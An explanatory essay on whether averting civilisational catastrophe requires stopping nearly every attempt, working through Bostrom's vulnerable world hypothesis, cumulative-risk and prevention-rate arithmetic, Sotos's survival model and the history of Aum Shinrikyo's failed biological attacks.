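# Does preventing catastrophe require near-total prevention?

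## What does it mean to say that catastrophe must be prevented almost totally?

Near-total prevention is the idea that a society must stop almost every attempt at certain kinds of mass destruction, because even one or a few successes would do more harm than it could bear. Ordinary law enforcement works to a lower standard. It fails to prevent some murders in every country, but countries survive them. Philosophers and policy researchers disagree about whether some future technology, such as an easily made pathogen, could make that standard too low, and about how much privacy, liberty and national independence would have to be given up to meet a higher one. Much of the debate goes back to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

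Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) illustrates the worry with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, which is a large part of why only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard cannot explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, someone leaks the reason or a foreign scientist rediscovers the method. Governments can confiscate glass and batteries, but stray pieces of glass will remain for years, and some people will use them to destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happens.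 In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under informants, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, they fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

If the police in that world caught nine bombers out of ten, they would be doing superb work by present standards, but the country would still lose many cities. So it seems that the state must catch nearly all bombers before they act, and can do so only by watching everybody. That conclusion combines several claims about technology, human motives and government. Bostrom's story illustrates them all, but he stipulated its physics, so it cannot establish any of them for the actual world.

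### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It also cannot return a ball to the urn once it has drawn one.

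Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is a conditional with an escape clause. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for today's world order, and he defines it by three features:

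1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out illegal acts by individuals or small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

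Preventive policing here means detecting and stopping people before they carry out a prohibited act, rather than punishing them afterwards. The distinction matters because the threat of prison will not deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would carry out such an act even if it ruined them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that the first two features describe a civilisation mostly by what it lacks. Defining things this way builds much of the remedy into the hypothesis. Anyone who accepts it also accepts that, for at least one technology, every defence available within today's order will probably fail. The opening condition poses another difficulty. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, calls the phrase about continuing technological development ambiguous.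 He reads Bostrom as treating invention as close to a random process, when people could also direct it at the source. Development that avoids its most dangerous branches is still development, and the hypothesis is much less plausible if development is directed this way than if it is blind.

Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, a fall in world GDP of over half that lasts more than a decade, or anything equally bad. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom compares the economic threshold to the Great Depression, which cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most. Output had recovered most of that loss a few years later.

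Devastation in Bostrom's sense is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe but sets it aside. He is asking whether the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks that something well short of extinction would be. That seems right, but a civilisation that lost a seventh of its people might rebuild and learn from what happened. The argument that humanity gets no second chance therefore applies in full only to existential catastrophe, and the case for near-total prevention of devastation has to rest mainly on the size of the harm.

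### Reliability, coverage and duration

"Near-total" can describe how reliably a system stops each attempt, how many people and places it covers, or how long the protection lasts.

Bostrom writes of stopping dangerous acts with "extremely high reliability" and, for the worst pathogens, "virtually perfect reliability", but he gives no figure. The natural way to quantify this is the prevention rate, the share of otherwise successful attempts that a measure stops. His phrases would fit rates as far apart as 99 per cent and 99.9999 per cent. He is more definite about which acts he means, namely those that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. A state could be very bad at stopping burglary and still meet his standard. But even to enforce a narrow ban that almost nobody wants to break, the police may have to watch everyone if the ingredients are everywhere and they cannot tell in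 advance who will misuse them.

Coverage is a separate matter from reliability. Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to go without the safeguards if a single malicious release could start a pandemic that kills billions. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe apply the same standard to individuals. If a technology is destructive and easy enough to use, even one person evading surveillance would be too many. Gaps in coverage can make a highly reliable system less effective overall. If a system stops 99 per cent of attempts in the countries that run it, but only 90 per cent of attempts begin there, it prevents about 89 per cent of all attempts. That share falls further if attackers move to countries outside the system.

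How long prevention must last also matters. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The one in "easy nukes" opens with the discovery and closes when people can affordably keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology has regressed so far that nobody can produce them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable for good. Five years of harsh emergency controls while laboratories develop a vaccine is a very different proposal from permanent controls, even at the same prevention rate.

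The vaccine example also shows the difference between preventing an attack and limiting the damage afterwards. Police prevent an attack if they arrest someone before he releases a pathogen. Doctors who detect the outbreak early and contain it haven't prevented the attack, but they may keep deaths far below Bostrom's threshold. The better the response, the more attacks a society can survive, and the lower the prevention rate it needs. So anyone who says that nearly every attempt must be stopped is assuming that the response will be weak. That is a fair assumption about a nuclear explosion in a city, against which Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology. It is much less obviously fair about disease, and he wants more work on outbreak monitoring, public health capacity and air filtration.

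### Risk in a year and risk over a century

How long protection must last matters so much because small risks add up. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse. Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one stated period, such as a year or a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a whole run of periods. If the period risk is r in each of N periods, and the periods are independent of one another, then the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^N, and therefore:

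cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a hundred years safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.37. The cumulative risk over the century is therefore about 63 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent in the sixty-ninth year. A risk that a government might ignore in any one budget is thus more likely than not to lead to catastrophe within the lifetimes of people born today.

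The formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If the vulnerability closes after ten years, the same 1 per cent a year comes to under 10 per cent in total. Thorstad uses the distinction to warn people who promise large and lasting reductions in risk. He calculates that for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to fall to roughly two in a million per century and stay there. People alive now can do something about the risk in their own century but have far less control over the risk a thousand centuries on, so no single generation can deliver protection that is near-total in duration.

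### From "easy nukes" to intrusive control

Bostrom lists four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change the spread of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He finds limited promise in the first two and concentrates on the others. With his reasoning as a skeleton, the full argument for intrusive control can run like this:

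1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain a capability that makes civilisational devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. Development will continue, because a worldwide halt is unrealistic and would itself be ruinous.
3. Some people will want to use the capability destructively, whatever governments do to change their minds or to threaten them.
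4. Narrower measures, such as secrecy and controls on materials, will fail against at least some of these capabilities.
5. Against those capabilities, very few successful attempts are enough for devastation, and no response afterwards can keep the harm below the threshold. Protection must therefore be near-total in reliability and coverage for as long as the vulnerability lasts.
6. Only preventive policing based on close surveillance of everyone, together with global governance strong enough to bind every state, can protect people to that standard.
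7. The warning may be too short for governments to build such a system once the danger is visible.
8. The harm averted outweighs the cost in liberty and the danger that someone will abuse the system.
9. Governments should therefore build the system, and build it in advance.

This form of the argument concerns destruction by individuals and small groups. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that arise from states' incentives or from the combined effect of many small harms, and watching every citizen may be irrelevant to these.

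Much of the disagreement is about premise 6. Bostrom claims that stronger policing and governance are necessary for a *general* ability to stabilise civilisation, one that would work against any technology drawn from the urn, including those nobody has thought of. That may well require something like his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Protection against two or three identifiable technologies is a smaller goal and may be achievable by other means. Ćirković thinks there are further options even at the general level. He would map the space of possible technologies in advance to find the black balls and avoid drawing them, and he would shrink the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarianism, which he believes radicalises many of the residual's members. He offers these as additions to Bostrom's framework. They would overturn premise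 6 only if they lowered the risk far enough by themselves, and he concedes that a comprehensive map of technology is a long way off.

Bostrom calls premise 1 an open question and claims only that the available evidence does not justify confidence that it is false. Nielsen approves, since a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He names a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and sees a range of positions in between. He also describes how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of thinly coated magnesium, fire would be almost unknown until chemists understood enough to start a fire, which could then spread across the sands and burn everything in its path. The example shows that not knowing of a black ball is weak evidence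 that none exists, but it does not help estimate how likely one is on Earth.

Bostrom does not assert premise 8 either. He names serious dangers in surveillance and world government, including despotic regimes better protected against rebellion and a world government that a harmful ideology might capture permanently. He declines to judge the overall balance, but claims there is a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a genuine reason that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason, in his view, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a reader who puts that probability at 5 per cent has about a tenth as much reason as one who puts it at 50.

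Journalists have sometimes attributed stronger claims to Bostrom. In April 2019, after he presented these ideas at a TED conference and some months before the journal version appeared, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, which reported that he had argued for mass surveillance. Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that two structural features of the world order leave it exposed to a black ball, and that a general capacity to deal with one would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, as well as ways of resolving the worst coordination problems between states. That description of the published text is fair, but the claim is still strong because it amounts to premise 6, and a reader who also accepts premises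 1 and 8 will reach a conclusion close to the headline.

His practical advice is milder than either. He suggests that anyone trying to make civilisation safer might sensibly begin with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat the advice but warn that such measures cover only some of the possible scenarios and may not work for long.

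## Why might stopping most attempts not be enough?

A partial measure, such as closer oversight of laboratories, stops some attempts at mass destruction and misses others. Whether that prevents devastation depends on how many attempts people make while the danger lasts and how many must succeed to cause it. If one success is enough and attempts are frequent, stopping nine in ten only postpones the disaster. The same rate would be more than sufficient if devastation took a billion small acts.

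### How many successes it takes

Bostrom sorts civilisational vulnerabilities into four types by who does the damage and why. He does not classify them by how many attempts must succeed to cause a catastrophe, although that number largely determines how reliable prevention has to be.

His Type 1 covers technologies, such as "easy nukes", that are so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world order changes. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other, as two of his variants show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities might survive, so he doubts that this amounts to a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill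 can produce in a year a pathogen that kills billions from a single point of release, so one team is enough to devastate civilisation. He expects that civilisation would then probably last only a few years in the semi-anarchic default condition.

The original "easy nukes" story lies between these two. No single bomber could devastate civilisation, but Bostrom thinks that hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. The required prevention rate here depends on how many people try. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation could absorb the loss of 300 cities. If 1,000 people try to destroy one each, the police have to stop 70 per cent of them. If 8,000 try, which is one person in a million worldwide, the police have to stop about 96 per cent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. Every arrest would still save a city,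 so stopping half of the 8,000 would save 4,000 cities even though it would be a failure by Bostrom's standard.

Stopping most attempts to release a pathogen saves nobody if one successful release kills everyone the others would have killed. If 1,000 teams try and the police stop each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, one team gets through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the police would need to stop each team with a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

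Type 2b, or "worse global warming", is the opposite case. Many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3. No individual can destroy civilisation, and the police do not have to intercept anyone. Dangerous concentrations take time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and Bostrom calls it tolerable if a few slip through. In another example, a private act saves each person who does it a small share of their income, and civilisation collapses if half the world's people do it. Stopping slightly more than half would be enough, even if everyone was tempted. The difficulty is getting governments to agree on the rule, since Bostrom suspects that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income would tempt at least half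 of humanity.

Some threats of this type leave less room for partial prevention. Bostrom also describes a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. The police would have to catch it early, because it may become uncontrollable as it grows from ten people to ten thousand. Some emissions are tolerable because each tonne adds about as much harm as the last and does not lead to further emissions.

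In Type 2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have ordinary reasons to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Either superpower could have struck first and come through relatively unharmed, so each would have been afraid to wait. One attack is enough here too, but there may be only two possible attackers, and each is a government that commands its own police. It makes more sense to ask how likely war is in each crisis, and how many crises there will be. Nuclear strategists widely credit missile submarines with lowering that likelihood from the mid-1960s, because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all in a first strike. This changed the incentives in every crisis at once. People still disagree about how much danger remained. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts the superpowers'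 chance of avoiding nuclear war below even, as well as scholars who think the danger was always very low. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily worsen vulnerabilities of this type as relieve them.

Finally, a Type 0 catastrophe can happen without malice or bad incentives, because the technology carries a hidden risk that destroys people who use it in good faith. The standard illustration is a physics experiment that creates a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical strange matter that converts all the ordinary matter it touches. Bostrom regards the chance of this as negligible unless the analysis contains a hidden mistake, but such mistakes do occur. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. If a single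 trial of a technology can cause a catastrophe, persuading nine laboratories out of ten to refrain does not prevent it when the tenth goes ahead.

Safety arguments about such risks have to meet an unusually high standard. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* illustrates this with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. A team of physicists had argued that the collider was safe because the Moon has survived bombardment by cosmic rays throughout its history. If running the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been about e^−10,000, or practically zero. But if the chance of catastrophe at the collider were one in 10,000, the team's most conservative assumptions would imply only about one dangerous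 strangelet on the Moon, which it would have an e^−1, or 37 per cent, chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain catastrophe but almost none against a one-in-10,000 chance. For a population of eight billion, that chance still means 800,000 expected deaths.

### Protection as strong as its weakest link

The demand for near-total reliability thus fits the single-release pathogen best, and there it applies between countries as well as within them. Economists call goods with this structure "weakest-link" public goods. A public good benefits everybody, including people who did not help to pay for it, and economists traditionally assumed that its supply is the sum of all contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the "weakest-link" rule, the community gets only the smallest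 amount that any member provides. A short correction under the same title (Hirshleifer, 1985) writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount that all members enjoy. Under the "best-shot" rule, the community gets the largest single contribution.

Emission cuts follow the summation rule, since a tonne saved anywhere counts the same. Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot problem, because one successful laboratory can serve the world. If a single release of a pathogen could cause catastrophe, keeping it out of malicious hands is close to a weakest-link problem, which is why Bostrom will not exempt any state from the safeguards.

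Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule encourages free riding the least of the three structures, even though it sounds like the worst. Communities supply too little of most public goods because each member hopes to rely on the others' efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who does less lowers his own protection along with everyone else's, so he gains much less by it. The temptation is greatest under best-shot, where one member's effort makes everyone else's redundant. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with players who chose their contributions in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed them under all three rules.

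It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. The rule gives each country a veto, and it discourages only free riders, which want the protection but hope not to pay for it. Bostrom's delinquent state instead refuses the safeguards because it values personal freedom more, or because its constitution guarantees privacy. Telling it that its own citizens will be less safe may not change its mind. Some countries may also be willing but too poor to pay for the safeguards, in which case richer countries would have an interest in paying for them.

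One gap can account for most successful attempts even if the threat doesn't follow the minimum rule exactly. If equal numbers of attempts originate in each of a hundred countries, and ninety-nine countries stop 99.9 per cent of them while the other stops none, together they stop 98.9 per cent. But 91 per cent of the successful attempts come from the one lax country. Even if the other ninety-nine stopped every attempt, the number of successes would fall by only 9 per cent.

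### Why halving the number of attackers might achieve little

Bostrom thinks that if education, better mental health care or some other benign influence halved the apocalyptic residual, a 5 or 10 per cent fall in the Type 1 danger would be more plausible than a fall by half, at least before any indirect effects. He explains why without giving a formula, but the following reconstruction produces his numbers.

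Suppose A people are willing and able to attack, and it takes K successful attackers to devastate civilisation. Devastation follows if A is at least as large as K. Halving A therefore prevents devastation only if K is greater than A/2 but no greater than A. If K is smaller than that, the remaining attackers are still enough, and if K is larger, the original group was already too small.

So the question is how likely K is to fall in that gap. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a black-ball technology would be. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let him kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. That means spreading belief about K evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a value between 1 and 10 is as probable as one between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. On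 such a logarithmic scale, the distance from A/2 to A is always log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of an order of magnitude. If the possible values of K cover k orders of magnitude, then:

fall in the probability of devastation = 0.30 / k

This is 10 percentage points with three orders of magnitude and 5 with six. Bostrom's list of death tolls spans about four, which gives 7.5 points, the middle of his range.

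However, these are percentage points, and they match his "per cent of Type-1 risk" only if devastation was almost certain to begin with. Halving the number of attackers removes a larger share of the risk when there are fewer of them. If k = 4, with K between 1 and 10,000, then 10,000 attackers make the probability of devastation 100 per cent, and halving their number lowers it to 92.5 per cent. With 100 attackers, halving lowers it from 50 to 42.5 per cent, which cuts the risk by 15 per cent. With 10, it falls from 25 to 17.5 per cent, a cut of 30 per cent.

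Bostrom uses this argument against relying on changes in people's motives, but the arithmetic is the same whether educators win over half of all attackers or police stop half of them. Each tenfold cut in the number of attackers lowers the probability by 1/k, which is 33 points if k is 3 and 17 if k is 6. Stopping 99 per cent of them amounts to two tenfold cuts and so lowers it by 67 or 33 points, provided the risk was at least that high to begin with. On these assumptions, going from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the probability by as much as going from nothing to 90, so there is no threshold that prevention must reach before it works.

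The argument's strength depends on the assumption that K is evenly spread, which Bostrom qualifies with "arguably". That assumption is reasonable when people know almost nothing about K, but knowing something about a particular technology can change the answer completely. If people expect 500 attackers, halving that number prevents devastation if they know that K is 300, but does nothing to prevent it if they know that one release is enough.

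### Many people and many years

The reconstruction above treats attackers as a fixed group who all act. But most people who could do great harm do nothing in any given year, and some never will, so the danger accumulates over time. The physician John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a simple model of this process. Suppose that E people are each able to end civilisation (Sotos writes N for their number), and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The probability that civilisation survives to year y is then:

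survival to year y = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the same compounding as in the formula for cumulative risk, except that the risk now grows with the number of people as well as with the number of years. To find the median survival time, which civilisation has an even chance of outlasting, set the left-hand side to one half and solve for y. For small P the answer is close to:

median survival ≈ 0.69 / (EP)

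Sotos assumes that each person able to create a civilisation-ending plague has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. The median time until civilisation ends is then 231 years with 3,000 capable people and 23 years with 30,000. As a rough proxy for the actual number, he counts the scientists who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were about 180,000, which gives a median of 3.8 years. Both the probability and the number of capable people are open to serious doubt, but the model is still useful for seeing the effect of prevention when the danger is this great.

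Sotos does not include a prevention rate, but one is easy to add. If the police stop a fraction q of otherwise successful attempts, P becomes P(1 − q). The table shows the results for two values of P, using his figure of 180,000 people.

| Attempts stopped | Median survival, P = one in a million | Risk over a century, P = one in a million | Risk over a century, P = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
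| None | 3.9 years | over 99.99% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 7.7 years | 99.99% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 39 years | 83% | 0.18% |
| 99% | 385 years | 16% | 0.018% |
| 99.4% | 642 years | 10% | 0.011% |
| 99.9% | 3,851 years | 1.8% | 0.0018% |

If P is one in a million, stopping half of all attempts doubles the median survival time but leaves civilisation with only about a one in 8,000 chance of surviving the century. Stopping 90 per cent raises that chance to one in six. Most of the improvement comes as the prevention rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century requires a rate of about 99.4 per cent. If Sotos's inputs are right, there is a strong case for near-total prevention.

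An average rate can also hide who gets through. Sotos considers a plague that costs a billion dollars to make, so that only 2,755 people and families could afford it. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, the median time to catastrophe is 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 per cent chance each year, the median drops to 4.2 years. Stopping all of the other 2,754, more than 99.9 per cent of those capable of the act, would raise it only to 4.3. Sotos shows that, as long as nobody's annual probability is above about one in ten, a person who is k times as dangerous as the rest counts as k people. The overall risk depends on the sum of everyone's probabilities, so a careful search for the few most dangerous people may lower it more than equal attention to everybody.

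Sotos mainly argues that a superintelligent machine would add little to the dangers that people already pose. In the 3,000-person case, one more actor with the same P shortens the median by 28 days. And if people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a new actor can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Halving the number of attempts looks ineffective for the same reason, since a nearly certain disaster remains nearly certain after half of its causes are removed. By that measure, most partial versions of Sotos's own remedy, reducing the number of people able to cause a collapse and the probability that they will, would also seem hardly worthwhile.

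### When halving the attempts halves the risk

In the last column of the table, by contrast, each of the 180,000 people has only a one-in-a-billion chance per year, so the risk over a century is 1.8 per cent with no prevention at all. Stopping half of the attempts cuts it to 0.9 per cent, and stopping 90 per cent cuts it to 0.18 per cent. The risk now falls in proportion to the share of attempts stopped. There is still a case for stopping more, as there is for reducing any serious risk, but getting close to 100 per cent has no special benefit.

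Both columns come from the same formula. Let M be the number of successful attempts to expect over the whole period if nobody prevents any. With 180,000 people over a century, M is 18 when P is one in a million and 0.018 when P is one in a billion. A prevention rate of q leaves M(1 − q) expected successes, and the risk of at least one is:

risk = 1 − e^(−M(1 − q))

Halving the number of attempts does little to reduce the risk only when at least one success is already close to certain. When the expected number of successes, M(1 − q), is far above one, the risk is close to 100 per cent and stays there until prevention has brought that number down to a handful. When the expected number is far below one, the risk is almost equal to it, so halving attempts roughly halves the risk.

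The required prevention rate therefore depends on M, the expected number of catastrophes without prevention, and on the risk that people will accept. If they will accept a 10 per cent risk, they need to stop 99.4 per cent of attempts when M is 18, 94 per cent when it is 1.8, and only 41 per cent when it is 0.18. When M is 0.1, they don't need to stop any. Saying that nearly every attempt must be stopped therefore means that M is many times higher than the risk people will accept.

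The length of the period matters as much as the number of attackers. Even with Sotos's higher figure for P, the risk in a single year is 16 per cent, and halving the attempts lowers it to about 9 per cent. For a government looking one year ahead, that is an excellent result. Over a century, the same policy gives almost no protection, although the extra years before a catastrophe still have some value.

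Nobody knows P to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose it lies between one in a billion and one in a million, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Averaged over that range, the risk for a century is about 50 per cent with no prevention. It falls to 40 per cent if the police stop half of the attempts, to 18 per cent if they stop 90 per cent, and to 2.5 per cent if they stop 99 per cent. Neither Bostrom nor Sotos makes this calculation, but it connects their arguments. Halving the attempts lowers the risk by ten points, as the logarithmic argument gave for three orders of magnitude, and for a similar reason: halving makes a large difference only for a narrow band of values of P. Yet stopping 90 per cent of attempts, which is well short of near-total prevention, removes almost two-thirds of the average risk. The remaining 18 per cent is still alarming, and whether people should reduce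 it further depends on what they would have to give up.

### What the model leaves out

These results depend on a very simple picture of how attacks happen, and some of its simplifications matter more than others.

Sotos's formula treats attackers as independent, but real attackers copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack the idea would be in everyone's mind. The effect of imitation depends on how many successful attacks it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose successful attacks come in waves of ten, so that Sotos's 18 expected successes in a century arrive in 1.8 expected waves. If a single release of a pathogen is enough, ten releases at once may be hardly worse than one, and the century's risk falls from near certainty to 83 per cent. With "easy nukes", waves are worse than separate attacks because they could destroy hundreds of cities before anyone had time to respond.

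The assumption of constant rates matters more. If the vulnerability closes after ten years, M is 1.8 instead of 18. Halving the attempts then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 17 to 41 per cent, so even a very imperfect measure helps a lot. The result is the same if the danger never ends but shrinks by a tenth each year. Bostrom similarly says that delaying a dangerous invention by even a month can be important while people are still working on a defence. But the rates could also rise. If the number of capable people keeps doubling, a measure that stops 90 per cent of attempts will let through as many as there were originally after little more than three doublings, and the police will have to keep improving just to hold the risk steady.

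Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) uses this kind of reasoning to reach a much bolder conclusion. It tries to explain why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has found any sign of it. It proposes that every species capable of space travel almost immediately learns to re-engineer its own genetics, and then dies out when an individual designs a pathogen that kills them all. A constant yearly risk does guarantee eventual extinction, although under Sotos's formula about one civilisation in a thousand would last more than ten times the median. But for every species to die out almost immediately, the risk must be high as well as constant, and no species can ever reduce it. The lack of any sign of alien life cannot confirm either claim, since it has many other possible explanations, including that intelligent life is rare.

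The model also leaves out learning. It assumes that the first successful attack ends civilisation and that earlier attempts change nothing. In reality, governments learn what to look for from foiled plots and botched attacks. Bostrom gives learning a large role in "easy nukes", where he thinks the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such a response would raise the prevention rate just when it mattered, but it would do terrible harm to the innocent people imprisoned. Learning helps much less against a pathogen that would end civilisation on its first successful release, although attempts that fail for technical reasons can still serve as warnings. Other attackers can also learn from those failures.

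In Sotos's model, P is the probability that a person ends civilisation in a given year, not the probability that they try. An estimate of P based on the number of people willing to try therefore has to allow for attempts that fail on their own and outbreaks that doctors contain. Sotos is pessimistic about containment. He argues that microbes can spread widely before anyone has a countermeasure ready, that living things are harder to repair than to break, and that defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one. He adds that covid-19 could have been far harder to fight if, like HIV, it had remained contagious for years without symptoms. These are good reasons to expect defence to lag behind, but they do not show that it fails every time. If one person in a million tries each year, one attempt in ten produces a working pathogen, and one outbreak in ten escapes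 control, then P is one in a hundred million. The median survival time for Sotos's 180,000 people is then 385 years even if the police stop nobody, the same as if they stopped 99 per cent of attempts and all the rest succeeded.

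## How many people could cause a catastrophe, and how many would try?

These calculations depend on how many people could end civilisation and how likely each of them is to try in a given year, and nobody has measured either. The overlap between the capable and the willing also matters, because scientists who would never try and fanatics who don't know how pose no danger of this kind. Bostrom regards "easy nukes" as a vulnerability because almost anyone could build the bomb, so almost everyone who wanted to use one could do so.

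### Counting capable people

The figure of 180,000 comes from Sotos's search of PubMed, a database of medical research, reported in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). He found 585,004 scientific publications from 2008 to 2015 under the index term "genetic techniques". These listed about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He uses these counts as a proxy for how many people could use "some yet-to-be-described genetic technique" to end civilisation, which none of them can do until the technique is described.

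Even if someone did describe it, the count would probably be far too high. A listed author may have contributed only the statistics or the patients, and Sotos accepts that the number of people who engineer organisms is "certainly far smaller". His own definition of a capable person is also much stricter than authorship. It requires the "full stack", meaning the ability to make or obtain the weapon and to deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but he estimates that only about two people have the full nuclear stack, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

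Even that number is disputable. Bostrom cites a claim that American presidents delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

The PubMed count also leaves out people who have the skills but don't publish, such as technicians and many scientists in industry or the military. The true number could rise quickly. Sotos imagines 200,000 hospitals employing perhaps a million people who write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses. If all of them could end civilisation, each would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year to keep the risk over ten years down to 1 per cent.

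### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

The best evidence on what a determined private group can achieve comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000. According to *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, it had over a billion dollars in assets. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology.

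In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed Aum's weapons programmes largely from interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum first tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. Members collected soil, hoping to grow the bacterium that produces it, and brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of yellow liquid in crude home-made tanks. In 1990 they sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody fell ill. It had not harmed mice in tests either, and a member who slipped into a tank nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks they most likely never had the right bacterium.

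In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, and the following year it sprayed 10 to 20 tonnes of slurry, first from the roof of one of its buildings and then from a truck. The bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. Members apparently knew this and hoped to make it lethal by genetic engineering, which they almost certainly could not have done. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

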